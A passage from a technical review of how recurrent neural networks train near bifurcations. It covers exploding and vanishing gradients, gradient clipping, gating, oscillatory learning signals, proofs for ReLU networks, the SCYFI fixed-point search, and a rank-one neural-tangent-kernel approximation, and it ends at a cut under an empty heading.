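Pascanu and colleagues therefore treat crossing from one basin to another as sufficient for exploding gradients. They count a move into a newly created attractor, or out of a vanishing one, as such a crossing. In their one-unit example, with a recurrent weight of 5, only two values of the bias are bifurcation points, but the state can cross a basin boundary over a range of values between them.

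They also proposed that a large gradient usually comes with large curvature in the same direction, so that the loss forms a steep wall. For example, the linear unit x(T) = x₀wᵀ has first derivative T x₀ wᵀ⁻¹ with respect to w and second derivative T(T − 1) x₀ wᵀ⁻². For x₀ = 0.5, w = 1.1 and T = 50, these are about 2,700 and 119,000. They also plotted the loss of a one-unit logistic network with a target of 0.7 after 50 steps, and the plot shows a high wall beside a broad, smooth region.

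An ordinary gradient step at the wall can throw the weights far away and undo earlier training. To prevent this, Pascanu and colleagues shorten the gradient g whenever its length exceeds a chosen threshold:

g ← (threshold / ‖g‖) · g

This technique, gradient clipping, keeps the direction of the step but limits its length, so the weights land in the smooth region near the wall and training can continue. Mikolov had earlier used a version that limited each component of the gradient separately.

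In a standard test of predicting the next character of English text, clipping reduced the error from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character on new text and from 1.46 to 1.34 on the training text. Because both fell, the researchers concluded that clipping helps optimisation itself and doesn't merely prevent overfitting.

Clipping cannot restore a gradient that has vanished, though. In a task where the network had to report the order of two symbols in a long stream, neither plain nor clipped gradient descent succeeded on sequences longer than 20 steps. Pascanu and colleagues then added a penalty that discouraged the error signal from changing in size as it passed back through the time steps. Training with both the penalty and clipping always succeeded on sequences of up to 200 steps. They note that the penalty has to be used with clipping because it moves the state away from attractors and closer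 to basin boundaries, which makes exploding gradients more likely.

These results show that limiting oversized steps helps, but they don't show that bifurcations cause the walls. Later evidence on the cause is mixed. Eisenmann and colleagues found that steep cliffs in the loss closely follow bifurcation curves in ReLU networks. But Ribeiro and colleagues saw no link between bifurcations and jumps in performance in their training runs.

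### How steep and curved the loss can become

Ribeiro and colleagues bound how steep the loss can be. Their theorem uses the Lipschitz constant L of the update rule, the largest factor by which a single update can stretch a small difference in the state or the weights. The bounds grow with the number of time steps N as follows.

| Lipschitz constant | Bound on the steepness of the loss | Bound on its curvature |
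|---|---|---|
| L > 1 | grows like L²ᴺ | grows like L³ᴺ |
| L = 1 | grows like N | grows like N³ |
| L < 1 | does not grow with N | does not grow with N |

For L = 1.1 and N = 100, L²ᴺ is about 190 million and L³ᴺ about 2.6 trillion. The theorem covers squared-error and cross-entropy losses and assumes that the states and weights stay bounded. The bound on curvature also requires the Jacobians to change smoothly.

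These are upper limits, so L > 1 allows a very steep loss without guaranteeing one. L reflects the worst case anywhere in the region, while the gradient depends only on the states the network visits. For the tanh unit with w = 1.1 and b = 0, an update can multiply a difference in the state by up to 1.1 near x = 0, so L is above 1. At either attractor, an update multiplies small differences by 0.82. The same network can therefore have exploding gradients near the basin boundary and vanishing gradients after it settles at an attractor.

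The example also shows why Ribeiro and colleagues separate vanishing gradients from the absence of attractors for memory. In a contractive network (L < 1), which has only one stable state, both problems occur. In a network with two attractors, gradients still vanish once the state has settled in one of them. Vanishing gradients during training are therefore not enough to tell whether the network lacks a memory or already has a robust one.

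The loss surface can also have many local minima, rather than being smooth apart from a single wall. Ribeiro and colleagues multiplied all the weights of a two-unit LSTM by a common factor s, with s = 1 giving the weights that had generated the data. Between about s = 0.9 and s = 1.45, a range that includes the correct weights, the network behaved chaotically and the loss had many local minima. Clipping helps after a single oversized step, but it provides no way to choose among many nearby minima.

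### What a forget gate changes

Rehmer and Kroll sought to explain why gated networks are easier to train than plain ones. They mapped the gradient of the one-unit tanh network over its weight and bias, and found that it was large along the bifurcation borders and small elsewhere. One run started close to the pitchfork, at w = 1.02 and b = 0, and the best weight was about 0.53. Gradient descent overshot into a flat region, from which it takes many steps to return. However, this run had to go from two stable states to one, which is the reverse of forming a memory.

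They argue that gates help by keeping these borders away from the weights reached during training, although for a single unit this holds only for the border where the state begins to alternate. About 12% of the gated two-unit networks they tried lay outside the region with a single stable state, compared with about 40% of the plain ones.

Rehmer and Kroll consider the larger single-state region an advantage because most of the physical systems they want to model settle to one equilibrium. It is not an advantage for a task that requires discrete memory, because training still has to leave that region.

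They also doubt that gates help with vanishing gradients, because a forget gate multiplies the old state by a number below 1 at every step. But a gate also brings a unit's multiplier closer to 1. For w = 1.1, adding a gate with a constant value of 0.9 raises the multiplier at the attractor from 0.82 to 0.98, and the effect of a state 50 steps earlier from 0.00005 to about 0.4. The gate does not change how far the attractor eventually moves when w changes, because the weight's smaller immediate effect exactly offsets the slower decay. Gates may therefore help both by moving some borders and by slowing the loss of the learning signal.

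### Learning signals that last without a stable fixed point

The argument of Bengio and colleagues applies to attractors that shrink small differences in every direction. A network might avoid the trade-off if its attractor preserved differences in one direction. Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023), in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, look for such attractors. They use Lyapunov exponents, which measure the average exponential rate at which a small difference grows or shrinks over a long time. Gradients vanish in directions with a negative exponent and explode in directions with a positive one. Where the exponent is zero, they neither vanish nor explode exponentially.

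A stable fixed point has only negative exponents, whereas a continuous attractor, such as a line of fixed points, has a zero exponent along the line. Both a stored value and its learning signal can therefore persist. But almost any small change in the weights destroys the line, and training changes the weights constantly. The original LSTM avoided this by fixing a unit's connection to itself at 1, so no trainable weight could break the line.

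Park and colleagues propose stable oscillations instead. In a continuous-time network, nearby states converge to a closed curve and then circulate around it. The network recovers from a nudge off the curve, but a nudge along it permanently moves the state ahead or behind in its cycle. A small shift along the curve is proportional to the network's velocity there, which repeats every cycle, so the shift can neither decay to zero nor grow without limit. A small change in the weights alters the curve's shape and timing but normally leaves the oscillation intact.

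Bengio and colleagues included periodic attractors in their trade-off, but the two claims concern different cases. In discrete time, each state in a stable four-state cycle is a stable fixed point of the map applied four times, so differences shrink in every direction. The zero exponent requires a continuous curve of possible phases. Motion around a closed curve in a discrete-time network can also lock into a cycle of finitely many states, which makes the learning signal vanish again.

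A network of n units with several independent oscillators can have up to n/2 zero exponents. If the oscillators synchronise perfectly, only one zero exponent remains. Park and colleagues conjecture that oscillations of this kind, alone or combined, are the only attractors that both survive small weight changes and carry a learning signal over any delay. They do not prove this, and their theory assumes weak inputs.

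To test the idea, they trained tanh networks and GRUs whose initial weights made pairs of units oscillate at different frequencies. Training could then change every connection. The benchmarks included copying a sequence after a long delay and classifying small colour photographs presented as sequences. On these two tasks, only the networks that started with oscillations learned reliably. The copying delay was 2,000 steps, according to Park and Sokół's seminar slides, *On asymptotic learning signals in recurrent networks*.

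An oscillation is harder to use as a memory than as a carrier of gradients. Reading a stored phase requires comparing it with a second oscillator that has exactly the same period. Small weight changes would break that match, much as they destroy a line of fixed points. The learning signal also oscillates, so for some delays it could push the weights in the wrong direction.

The networks often stopped oscillating by the end of training. On a version of the copying task with random delays, the final GRU showed no sign of oscillation. In such cases, the oscillations seem to have helped gradient descent reach a solution that stores the information in some other way. Neither the paper nor the slides identify what replaced the oscillations, so the networks may have formed stable fixed points or another kind of memory.

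## Proofs that some bifurcations make gradients explode or vanish

For a single tanh unit, the effect of a weight on an attractor's position is c/(1 − m), which grows without bound as the multiplier m approaches 1. In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, Eisenmann and colleagues proved related results for networks of any size, which they describe as the first formal proofs of a direct link between bifurcations and loss gradients. Their proofs concern ReLU networks, whose fixed points can be calculated exactly. They mainly use such networks to reconstruct dynamical systems from measured time series, such as a neuron's voltage.

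### Networks made of linear pieces

The piecewise-linear recurrent network has the update rule

z(t) = A z(t−1) + W max(z(t−1), 0) + h

Here z is the vector of the M units' states. The diagonal matrix A carries over part of each unit's state, W holds the connections between units, and h holds the biases. The ReLU function max(z, 0) leaves positive states unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

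Once it is known which units are positive, the rule becomes linear. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each positive unit and a 0 for every other unit. Then

z(t) = (A + WD) z(t−1) + h

Each unit is either positive or not, so there are 2ᴹ possible matrices D, one for each region of the state space. Two units give the four quadrants of a plane, and 20 units give about a million regions. The borders between regions lie where a unit's state is zero.

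Within a region, the fixed point is the solution of a set of linear equations:

z\* = (I − A − WD)⁻¹ h

The solution is a fixed point of the network only if it lies in the region whose D was used in the formula. Otherwise, Eisenmann and colleagues call it virtual. The multipliers of a fixed point are the eigenvalues of A + WD. A cycle of k states can be found the same way, but each state may lie in a different region, so there are about 2ᴹᵏ combinations of regions to consider.

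### Fixed points that run off to infinity or reach a border

A single unit can show both of the main bifurcations in the proofs if it excites itself through the ReLU:

z(t) = a z(t−1) + w max(z(t−1), 0) + h

The map has slope a for negative states and a + w for positive ones. It has a fixed point at h/(1 − a) if that number is negative, and one at h/(1 − a − w) if that number is positive.

In a **degenerate transcritical bifurcation**, a fixed point or a point of a cycle tends to infinity while one of its multipliers tends to 1. This happens in the one-unit network if h = 0.1 and a + w rises to 1.

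| Slope a + w | Fixed point | Change in the fixed point per unit change in w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 100,000 |

Once the slope exceeds 1, the formula gives a negative number, so the fixed point is virtual. Positive states then grow without limit.

In a **border-collision bifurcation**, a fixed point or cycle reaches a border between regions. Either its behaviour changes qualitatively as it crosses, or it meets another fixed point or cycle on the border and both disappear. For example, when a = 0.5, w = 1.5 and h = −0.1, the unit has a stable fixed point at −0.2 and an unstable one at 0.1. As h rises to zero, both move to the border at z = 0, where they meet and vanish.

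If h falls through zero instead, a stable and an unstable fixed point appear together, as in a saddle-node bifurcation. However, the stable point has a multiplier of 0.5 from the start, whereas in a saddle-node bifurcation the multiplier starts at 1. The stable point is therefore strongly attracting as soon as it exists, although its basin is at first very narrow on one side.

A single border collision can also replace one attractor with two, the number needed to store a bit. Eisenmann and colleagues analysed two-unit networks by hand and showed that raising a bias through zero could turn a stable fixed point into a stable 2-cycle and a stable 3-cycle, each with its own basin.

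### The exploding-gradient theorem

Theorem 1 concerns a network with a stable fixed point or cycle that undergoes a degenerate transcritical bifurcation when a parameter θ reaches θ₀. For every starting state in the attractor's basin, the norm of the loss gradient tends to infinity as θ approaches θ₀.

The gradient here is the derivative of the loss at one time step, L(t), with respect to the parameters, not an early state. The proof begins by splitting it in two:

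∂L(t)/∂θ = [∂L(t)/∂z(t)] · [∂z(t)/∂θ]

A parameter affects the present state both directly and through the previous state, so the second factor follows the recursion

∂z(t)/∂θ = J · ∂z(t−1)/∂θ + ∂⁺z(t)/∂θ

where J is the Jacobian and the last term is the direct effect. At a fixed point, ∂z/∂θ is the same at both time steps, which gives

∂z\*/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂⁺z\*/∂θ

This extends c/(1 − m) to many units. The inverse of I − J contains the factor 1/det(I − J), and the determinant reaches zero when a multiplier of J reaches 1. For a cycle of k states, the product of the k Jacobians replaces J.

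The last step extends the result to the whole basin. A trajectory that converges to the attractor eventually passes through the same regions as the attractor. From then on it has the same Jacobians, so its derivative converges to the same value.

The proof therefore takes the limit as the number of time steps goes to infinity, so that the network settles, and then the limit as θ approaches θ₀. The printed theorem includes only the limit in θ, and the conference slides by Eisenmann and colleagues include only the limit in time.

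In the one-unit example, suppose the slope is exactly 1, h is 0.1 and the unit starts at zero. The derivative of the final state with respect to w is then 19 after 20 time steps and 49,950 after 1,000. With short trials, training may therefore cross the bifurcation with only a moderately large gradient.

The theorem is stated for any generic loss, but the proof does not account for how the factor ∂L(t)/∂z(t) behaves. With a squared-error loss and a finite target, this factor grows as the state diverges, so the conclusion holds. With a cross-entropy loss, the factor can shrink exponentially if the growing state favours the correct class, so the gradient can tend to zero.

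### The vanishing-gradient theorem

By Theorem 2, if a stable fixed point or cycle undergoes a border-collision bifurcation at θ₀, the loss gradient instead tends to zero as θ approaches θ₀. This again holds for every starting state in the basin of attraction.

The proof uses the same formula, but the relevant term is the direct effect, ∂⁺z\*/∂θ. A weight multiplies the state of the unit it comes from. If that unit is at the border, its state is zero, so a small change in the weight has no direct effect. In the one-unit example with a = 0.5, the derivative of the stable fixed point with respect to a is h/(1 − a)² = 4h, which goes to zero as h does.

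The theorem is stated for the parameters A, W and h, but the proof covers only A and W. Each bias in h acts directly on its unit, whatever the unit's state. In the one-unit example, the derivative of the fixed point with respect to h stays at 1/(1 − a) = 2 up to the border.

The argument also applies only to weights that multiply the state of the unit at the border. In a network of 10 units, these are 10 of the 100 entries that A and W can have, and the derivatives for the other 90 need not vanish. The proof for cycles is also incomplete, because a weight acts at every point of the cycle and the proof includes only its effect at the point on the border. The proof does show that, for a fixed point at a border, the gradient vanishes for the weights that multiply that unit's state.

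A corollary extends the claim to the degenerate flip bifurcation, in which a multiplier reaches −1 and every state near the fixed point returns to itself after two steps. Eisenmann and colleagues show that this bifurcation coincides with a border collision of a 2-cycle, and they infer from Theorem 2 that the gradient vanishes. The one-unit network is a counterexample. When a + w approaches −1 and h is positive, the fixed point approaches h/2 and its derivative with respect to w approaches h/4 rather than zero.

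The loss can jump at a border even when the gradient vanishes there, because the network may behave very differently on the other side. In their appendix, Eisenmann and colleagues describe a fixed point that loses stability as it crosses the border, after which gradients explode. In the one-unit example, both fixed points are gone once h is positive. The state becomes positive, then more than doubles at every time step.

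### SCYFI, a search for fixed points and cycles

Eisenmann and colleagues developed SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed points) to find bifurcations in larger networks.

1. Pick a region at random, which amounts to guessing which units are positive.
2. Solve the linear equations for that region's fixed point.
3. Check which region the solution lies in. If it is the region from step 1, the fixed point is real, and its multipliers show whether it is stable.
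4. If the solution lies elsewhere, it is virtual. Take the region it lies in as the next guess and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of failed guesses, start again from a new random region. Stop after a set number of restarts that find nothing new.

To find cycles of k states, the algorithm guesses k regions at once. Running it at many parameter values, or after successive training steps, shows when a fixed point or cycle appears, disappears or changes stability.

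Step 4 makes the search efficient. An exhaustive search for a cycle of 10 states in a two-unit network has about a million combinations of regions to try, and the number quadruples with each extra state. In tests on two-unit networks, the number of combinations SCYFI tried grew only in proportion to the cycle's length.

Eisenmann and colleagues also built networks of increasing size, each with a known fixed point, and measured the computation needed to find it. With weights of typical size, the computation grew roughly with the square of the number of units, while an exhaustive search takes twice as much computation with each added unit. With small weights and a stable fixed point, the growth was much slower than quadratic.

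SCYFI's cost provably grows at most linearly under certain conditions, including ‖A‖ + ‖W‖ < 1. But this condition makes the network contractive, which rules out a discrete memory. For networks with several attractors, the evidence that SCYFI is efficient comes from experiments. Enough random restarts are guaranteed to find every fixed point and cycle, but with 20 units it takes about 4.8 million restarts to have a 99% chance of starting in any given region.

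In an independent test, SCYFI missed some of the 17 fixed points of a 128-unit network trained in much the same way as one that had to remember an angle. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), who report the test in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, suspect that random starts tend to lead to the same few regions.

Their own method finds every fixed point if the recurrent weight matrix has low rank, which confines the relevant activity to a few dimensions. With rank 2, this activity lies in a plane, which the borders of 128 ReLU units divide into at most 8,257 regions. That is few enough to check them all, whereas the full state space has about 3 × 10³⁸ regions.

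Such misses can mislead researchers who use SCYFI to find when a bifurcation occurred. If SCYFI misses a fixed point at one training step and finds it at the next, the fixed point will seem to have just appeared.

### Cliffs and loss jumps in practice

To compare bifurcations with the loss surface directly, Eisenmann and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce a cycle of 16 states. They trained only two parameters, so they could map the whole surface. They used SCYFI to compute the bifurcation curves, and the cliffs in the loss lay along them. Two training runs from different starting points both crossed such curves, and in each run the loss jumped and the gradient norm rose suddenly at the crossing.

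The second experiment used recordings of membrane voltage from a rodent's cortical neuron. The researchers combined the voltage with delayed copies of itself into a six-dimensional signal, and trained a network with six state variables and 20 hidden ReLU units to reproduce it. The network had 272 parameters and about a million linear regions. Once well trained, it represented the neuron's spiking as a stable cycle of 39 states.

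The loss jumped sharply several times during training, and SCYFI identified a degenerate transcritical bifurcation at one of these jumps. Just before the bifurcation, the network already produced a voltage trace much like the neuron's. At the bifurcation, its state diverged towards minus infinity and the network lost the behaviour it had learned. The theorem predicts an exploding gradient in this situation.

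Two other training runs are closer examples of an attractor forming. In a network trained on a simulated spiking neuron, a border collision replaced a fixed point with a cycle. In a five-unit network trained to produce a 2-cycle, a simultaneous flip bifurcation and border collision destroyed a fixed point and created a 2-cycle. In both runs, the change coincided with a jump in the loss and gave the network the kind of attractor its task required.

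These runs show that bifurcations and loss jumps can coincide in networks too large to analyse by hand. They don't show how often a bifurcation leaves the loss unchanged, because the researchers started from jumps and looked for bifurcations. That question remains open, since Ribeiro and colleagues found no link between bifurcations and loss jumps in their runs. The loss can also change suddenly without a bifurcation. In *A ghost mechanism* (2025), Dinc and colleagues trained a network whose loss dropped abruptly without one, and Haputhanthri and colleagues also argue that other mechanisms can produce abrupt learning.

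### From losing an attractor to forming a memory

Both theorems assume that the network already has a stable fixed point or cycle, and they describe the gradient as that attractor approaches a bifurcation. A network that hasn't yet formed the memory is on the other side of the bifurcation. To cross it, training must rely on gradients from trajectories that settle somewhere else or don't settle, and the theorems don't cover these trajectories.

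The tasks also differ from memory tasks, because in the loss-surface and voltage experiments the network had to reproduce a single pattern of activity rather than remember which of several inputs it had received. Eisenmann and colleagues point out that their theorems hold with inputs too, because one can treat an input as an extra parameter or state variable. But they did not follow a network as it acquired separate stable states for separate inputs.

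Later work by the group mostly extends the tools for analysing trained networks. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, use the saddles that SCYFI finds to trace the boundaries between basins of attraction. One of their networks, with 15 units, had learned to choose between two options and had a stable fixed point for each. The two points were 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary, so disturbances of about the same size could push the network out of either state. Measuring these distances at successive training steps could show how robust a new memory is when it appears and how quickly it becomes more robust.

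*Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) adapts SCYFI to continuous time, where most candidate fixed points again turn out to be virtual. Neither paper adds a theorem about gradients at bifurcations. The 2023 paper also proves that a training method called generalized teacher forcing can prevent degenerate transcritical bifurcations. A later perspective article, *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe, 2025), describes sudden jumps in the training of recurrent models as linked to bifurcations both empirically and formally, but the formal link covers only particular bifurcations in ReLU networks.

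In a tanh network, neither of the main bifurcations in the theorems can occur. Every state stays between −1 and 1, so no fixed point can diverge to infinity, and the activation function has no kink to create a border. But the formula ∂z\*/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂⁺z\*/∂θ also holds for smooth networks, and a multiplier equals 1 at every saddle-node, so I − J has no inverse there.

A new stable state therefore responds differently to changes in the bias in the two kinds of network. In the one-unit ReLU example, the new fixed point moves by 2 for each unit change in the bias from the moment it appears. In a tanh unit, this rate is infinite at the saddle-node and falls as the new state moves away from it. So just after the memory forms in a tanh unit, the gradient is large for a state that has settled at the new fixed point, even though neither theorem applies.

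## How gradient descent behaves near a bifurcation

The formula ∂z\*/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂⁺z\*/∂θ describes how a single settled state responds to a change in the weights, but a training step changes all the weights and can shift every hidden state in every trial. Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026) argue in *State-Space NTK Collapse Near Bifurcations*, later revised as *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, that near a bifurcation nearly all of this shift lies along one direction. Their theory is an approximation with an error bound, and it covers smooth networks, such as tanh networks, to which the infinite-gradient theorem of Eisenmann and colleagues does not apply.

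### From errors in the hidden states to corrections

Let D be the matrix of derivatives of all hidden states with respect to all weights. It has one row for each unit at each time step of each trial, and one column for each weight or bias. Let e be the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the hidden states, which plays the role of an error signal. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is Dᵀe. A training step with learning rate r therefore changes the weights by −r Dᵀe, and to first order it changes the hidden states by

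δh = −r D Dᵀ e

The matrix DDᵀ is the neural tangent kernel of the hidden states. It converts errors in the states into the corrections that gradient descent makes.

Suppose a network has one unit and one trainable weight, and raising the weight by 1 would change the state by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 at three successive time steps. The correction to the three states must then have the proportions 1 : 2 : 3, whatever the errors are. Even if the only error is at the first time step, the correction changes the third state most. This kernel has rank one, so it can produce only one pattern of correction.

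With many weights, the kernel can produce many patterns but may strongly favour a few. The effective rank measures roughly how many patterns matter. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) uses a common definition, which treats the kernel's eigenvalues as shares of their total and takes the exponential of the shares' entropy. Two equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 99% and 1% give about 1.06.

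Much of the theory of neural tangent kernels assumes infinitely many units, which keeps the kernel essentially fixed during training. *The Global Empirical NTK* (Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) analyses finite networks, whose kernels change as they learn. It splits the kernel's action into three stages, in which errors travel back through time, pass through the weights, and produce changes that travel forward through the network's dynamics. A bifurcation affects the first and last stages because, near it, small changes persist for many time steps along one direction.

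### Reducing the network to one dimension

At an ordinary saddle-node or pitchfork bifurcation, only one direction is slow. If displacements in the others shrink, the state soon settles close to a curve, the centre manifold, which at the fixed point runs along the slow direction v. Near the bifurcation,

h(t) ≈ h\* + x(t) v

where the single number x(t) gives the position along the curve. Its update rule depends on a parameter μ, which measures how far the weights are from the bifurcation.

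A suitable change of coordinates turns this update rule into a normal form, the simplest polynomial with the same kind of bifurcation. For the tanh unit with w = 1 + μ and no bias, tanh(wx) ≈ wx − (wx)³/3 for small x. Measuring x in units of √3 then gives approximately (1 + μ)x − x³, the normal form of the pitchfork. The two match only near the bifurcation. Similarly, *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) shows that the curve of a gene regulation model resembles the saddle-node normal form only in a small region around the bifurcation.

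The five maps listed in the background section are normal forms. The table adds the two quantities that determine how x responds to μ.

| Bifurcation | Next value of x | Multiplier at x | Immediate effect of μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle-node | x + μ − x² | 1 − 2x | 1 |
| Pitchfork | (1 + μ)x − x³ | 1 + μ − 3x² | x |
| Transcritical | (1 + μ)x − x² | 1 + μ − 2x | x |
| Flip | −(1 + μ)x + x³ | −(1 + μ) + 3x² | −x |
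| Neimark–Sacker | (1 + μ)x − \|x\|²x, rotated by a fixed angle | size 1 + μ near x = 0, with a rotation | x, rotated |

A textbook chapter, *One-Parameter Bifurcations of Fixed Points in Discrete-Time Systems* (1995), treats only the saddle-node (which it calls the fold), the flip and the Neimark–Sacker as the simplest cases. The pitchfork usually also needs a symmetry, and the transcritical also needs a fixed point that exists on both sides of the bifurcation.

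If s(t) is the change in x(t) per unit change in μ, the derivative in D for unit i at time t and weight j is approximately

s(t) · vᵢ · ∂μ/∂θⱼ

The three factors are the sensitivity of x to μ, the unit's share in the slow direction, and the effect of the weight on μ. A matrix of such products has rank one, so the approximation reduces a matrix that may have millions of entries to three short lists.

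### How sensitivity grows over a trial

Proposition 1 of Hazelden and Shea-Brown concerns the growth of s(t). This sensitivity follows the same recursion as the derivatives in the ReLU proofs:

s(t+1) = (multiplier) · s(t) + (immediate effect of μ)

At a bifurcation the multiplier has size 1, so earlier contributions do not fade and s(t) grows in proportion to t. Near x = 0, the pitchfork and transcritical forms reduce to x(t+1) = (1 + μ)x(t), which gives the same derivative as for the tanh unit near zero:

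s(t) = t (1 + μ)ᵗ⁻¹ x(0)

At μ = 0, the sensitivity s at step t is t · x(0). Its norm over a trial of T steps is x(0) · √(1² + 2² + … + (T − 1)²), which grows like T^(3/2). The square root is 70 for T = 25 and about 573 for T = 100, so a trial four times as long has about eight times the sensitivity.

| Multiplier 1 + μ | Norm of s for T = 25, divided by x(0) | Norm of s for T = 100, divided by x(0) |
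|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 59 | 285 |
| 1 | 70 | 573 |

Lengthening the trial makes little difference away from the bifurcation. Near it, the kernel's largest eigenvalue grows like T³, where T is the trial length, because the kernel multiplies D by itself.

The growth in the table is exact only for the linear rule, and the x² and x³ terms slow it down. In the pitchfork form at μ = 0, a state that starts at 0.1 has a sensitivity of roughly 4 after 99 steps, compared with 9.9 under the linear rule. Past the pitchfork, as in the tanh unit, the sensitivity falls as the new attractors move apart. Without the cubic term, it would keep growing exponentially.

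High sensitivity does not by itself indicate a bifurcation. Roesch and Stumpf (2019), in *Parameter inference in dynamical systems with co-dimension 1 bifurcations*, asked how precisely one can infer a system's parameter and starting state from its trajectory. They measured this with the Fisher information, which is also built from derivatives of the trajectory. In continuous-time versions of the normal forms, the Fisher information was high at the bifurcation and along unstable fixed points, but rose little along stable ones. For some starting states in the saddle-node system, it peaked at the unstable fixed point instead of at the bifurcation. An unstable fixed point marks the edge of a basin in these systems, so the result agrees with Pascanu and colleagues' view that crossing such an edge is enough to make gradients explode.

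### When the approximation is accurate

Theorem 1 bounds the error of the rank-one approximation as a fraction of the approximation's own size. The bound has three terms:

- The first is the extent to which motion along v also moves the state in other directions. It tends to zero close to the bifurcation because the centre manifold runs along v there.
- The second is the effect of μ on the rest of the state, divided by the norm of s.
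- The third is the effect of all other changes to the weights, divided both by the norm of s and by how strongly the weights can move μ.

Suppose the bound's first term is 0.02, the two effects have sizes 1 and 2, the weights move μ at a rate of 0.5, and x(0) is 0.1. For T = 25, the norm of s is 7 and the bound is 0.02 + 1/7 + 2/(0.5 × 7) = 0.73, which is too loose to be useful. For T = 100, the norm is 57. If the two effects stay bounded at each time step, their sizes over the whole trial only double, and the bound falls to 0.19.

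The proof uses only the chain rule and the triangle inequality, so the substance of the theorem is in its assumptions. The most important assumption is that sensitivity outside the critical direction stays bounded as s becomes large. A second bifurcation close to the first would violate it.

### Several tasks at one bifurcation

If a network learns several tasks at once, their errors all pass through the same dominant direction. Let φ be the pattern s(t)v over all time steps and trials. For each task m, let aₘ be the sum of the products of its errors with the corresponding entries of φ. This number is the rate at which the task's loss rises as μ rises. If a is the total over all tasks and c is the squared length of the gradient of μ with respect to the weights, one training step changes μ by −r c a and the hidden states by −r c a φ. The loss of task m therefore changes by

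ΔLₘ ≈ −r c a aₘ

Task m improves if aₘ has the same sign as the total a, worsens if it has the opposite sign, and stalls if aₘ is zero. Hazelden and Shea-Brown call this effect tunnel vision. The total loss changes by −r c a², so it can keep falling while one task gets worse.

In an example with two tasks, each task has one hidden state and a loss of half the squared error. Task A's state is 1 below its target, and task B's is 1 above. Raising μ by 1 would raise A's state by 3 and B's by 1, so a_A = −1 × 3 = −3, a_B = 1 × 1 = 1, and a = a_A + a_B = −2. With r = 0.01 and c = 1, gradient descent raises μ by 0.02. This raises A's state by 0.06 and B's by 0.02, so to first order, A's loss falls by 0.06 and B's grows by 0.02.

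The outcome depends on how strongly B pulls on μ.

| a_B | Total a | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| 0 | −3 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | +0.06 | −0.10 |

In the fourth row, the two tasks cancel out and neither makes progress, although both still have errors. In the last row, B outweighs A. In a network that has to store several items, forming an attractor for one item can therefore temporarily worsen performance on another.

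Tasks also interfere away from bifurcations. Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *KPFlow*, measured this by comparing the correction to a task's hidden states produced by its own errors with the one produced by another task's errors. They trained 20 GRU networks on four tasks, which required reporting either a stimulus or its opposite, with or without a memory delay. Partway through training, the hidden states of tasks with the same response rule became more alike than those of tasks with the same delay. The interference measure, summed over training, grouped the tasks by response rule from the start. The measure is a cosine, which can take any value between −1 and 1, but if the rank-one approximation holds, both corrections lie along φ and the cosine can only be 1 or −1.

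### Tests in 32-unit networks

To check the approximation, Hazelden and Shea-Brown built 32-unit tanh networks with a known bifurcation of each type. They combined one critical direction (two for the Neimark–Sacker) with a random set of stable ones, then mixed them so that no single unit carried the critical direction. They ran each network for 1,024 time steps and kept the last six steps of two trajectories. This gave a matrix D with 2 × 6 × 32 = 384 rows and 1,056 columns, one for each weight and bias. They repeated this at 14 distances from the bifurcation and with five random seeds.

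At the closest distance, the mean results were as follows.

| Bifurcation | Effective rank of the kernel | Error of the predicted D |
|---|---|---|
| Pitchfork | 1.04 | 0.7% |
| Transcritical | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| Saddle-node | 1.01 | 3.3% |
| Flip | 1.07 | 8.4% |
| Neimark–Sacker | 2.08 | 7.5% |

The Neimark–Sacker bifurcation has an effective rank near 2 because two multipliers become critical together. The predictions used each network's linearised dynamics along the critical direction but were not fitted to the measured D. The test therefore strongly supports the claim that this direction dominates. It is weaker evidence that a polynomial without information from the network would predict the size of the response.

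The long trials also favoured the theory. Over 1,024 time steps, the contributions add up to 1,024 times that of a single step if the multiplier is 1, but only 5 times if it is 0.8. Over 25 steps, the totals are 25 times and 5 times.

### Tests during training

Dominance can still appear in short trials. In another experiment, a 64-unit student network learned to reproduce a fixed teacher network's trajectories from 256 starting states over 25 time steps. The teacher had four stable and five unstable fixed points. The student began with only one fixed point, so it had to create the rest. At the student's first pitchfork bifurcation, the loss dropped suddenly and the kernel's effective rank fell to about 1. The rank rose later as more bifurcations followed.

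A related test suggests that the first bifurcation can delay the next. A stable student was trained to match a teacher with two unstable directions. The student learned the first direction quickly, but the second took roughly 100 times as many training steps. The kernel's concentration on the first direction would explain the delay. However, the teacher's second direction was also less unstable, so it may have contributed less to the error from the start.

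The joint task is a more direct test of interference. The network had to settle at a different fixed point for each of two outer groups of starting states, and approach a closed orbit for a central group. It learned the fixed-point part near training step 8,800, when the loss on that part fell abruptly and the effective rank of the kernel collapsed. The loss on the orbit part rose at the same time and stayed high for much longer.

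The orbit loss rose just as the fixed points formed, as the formula predicts when the two parts pull μ in opposite directions. This rise is stronger evidence than the delay in learning the orbit, which could also occur if an orbit is simply harder to learn than two fixed points. A lack of capacity does not explain the delay, because the network eventually learned both parts. Hazelden and Shea-Brown found that most of the predicted changes in both losses at the main events in training closely matched the observed ones. They attribute the few large exceptions to effects outside the dominant direction.

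### Correcting only the dominant directions

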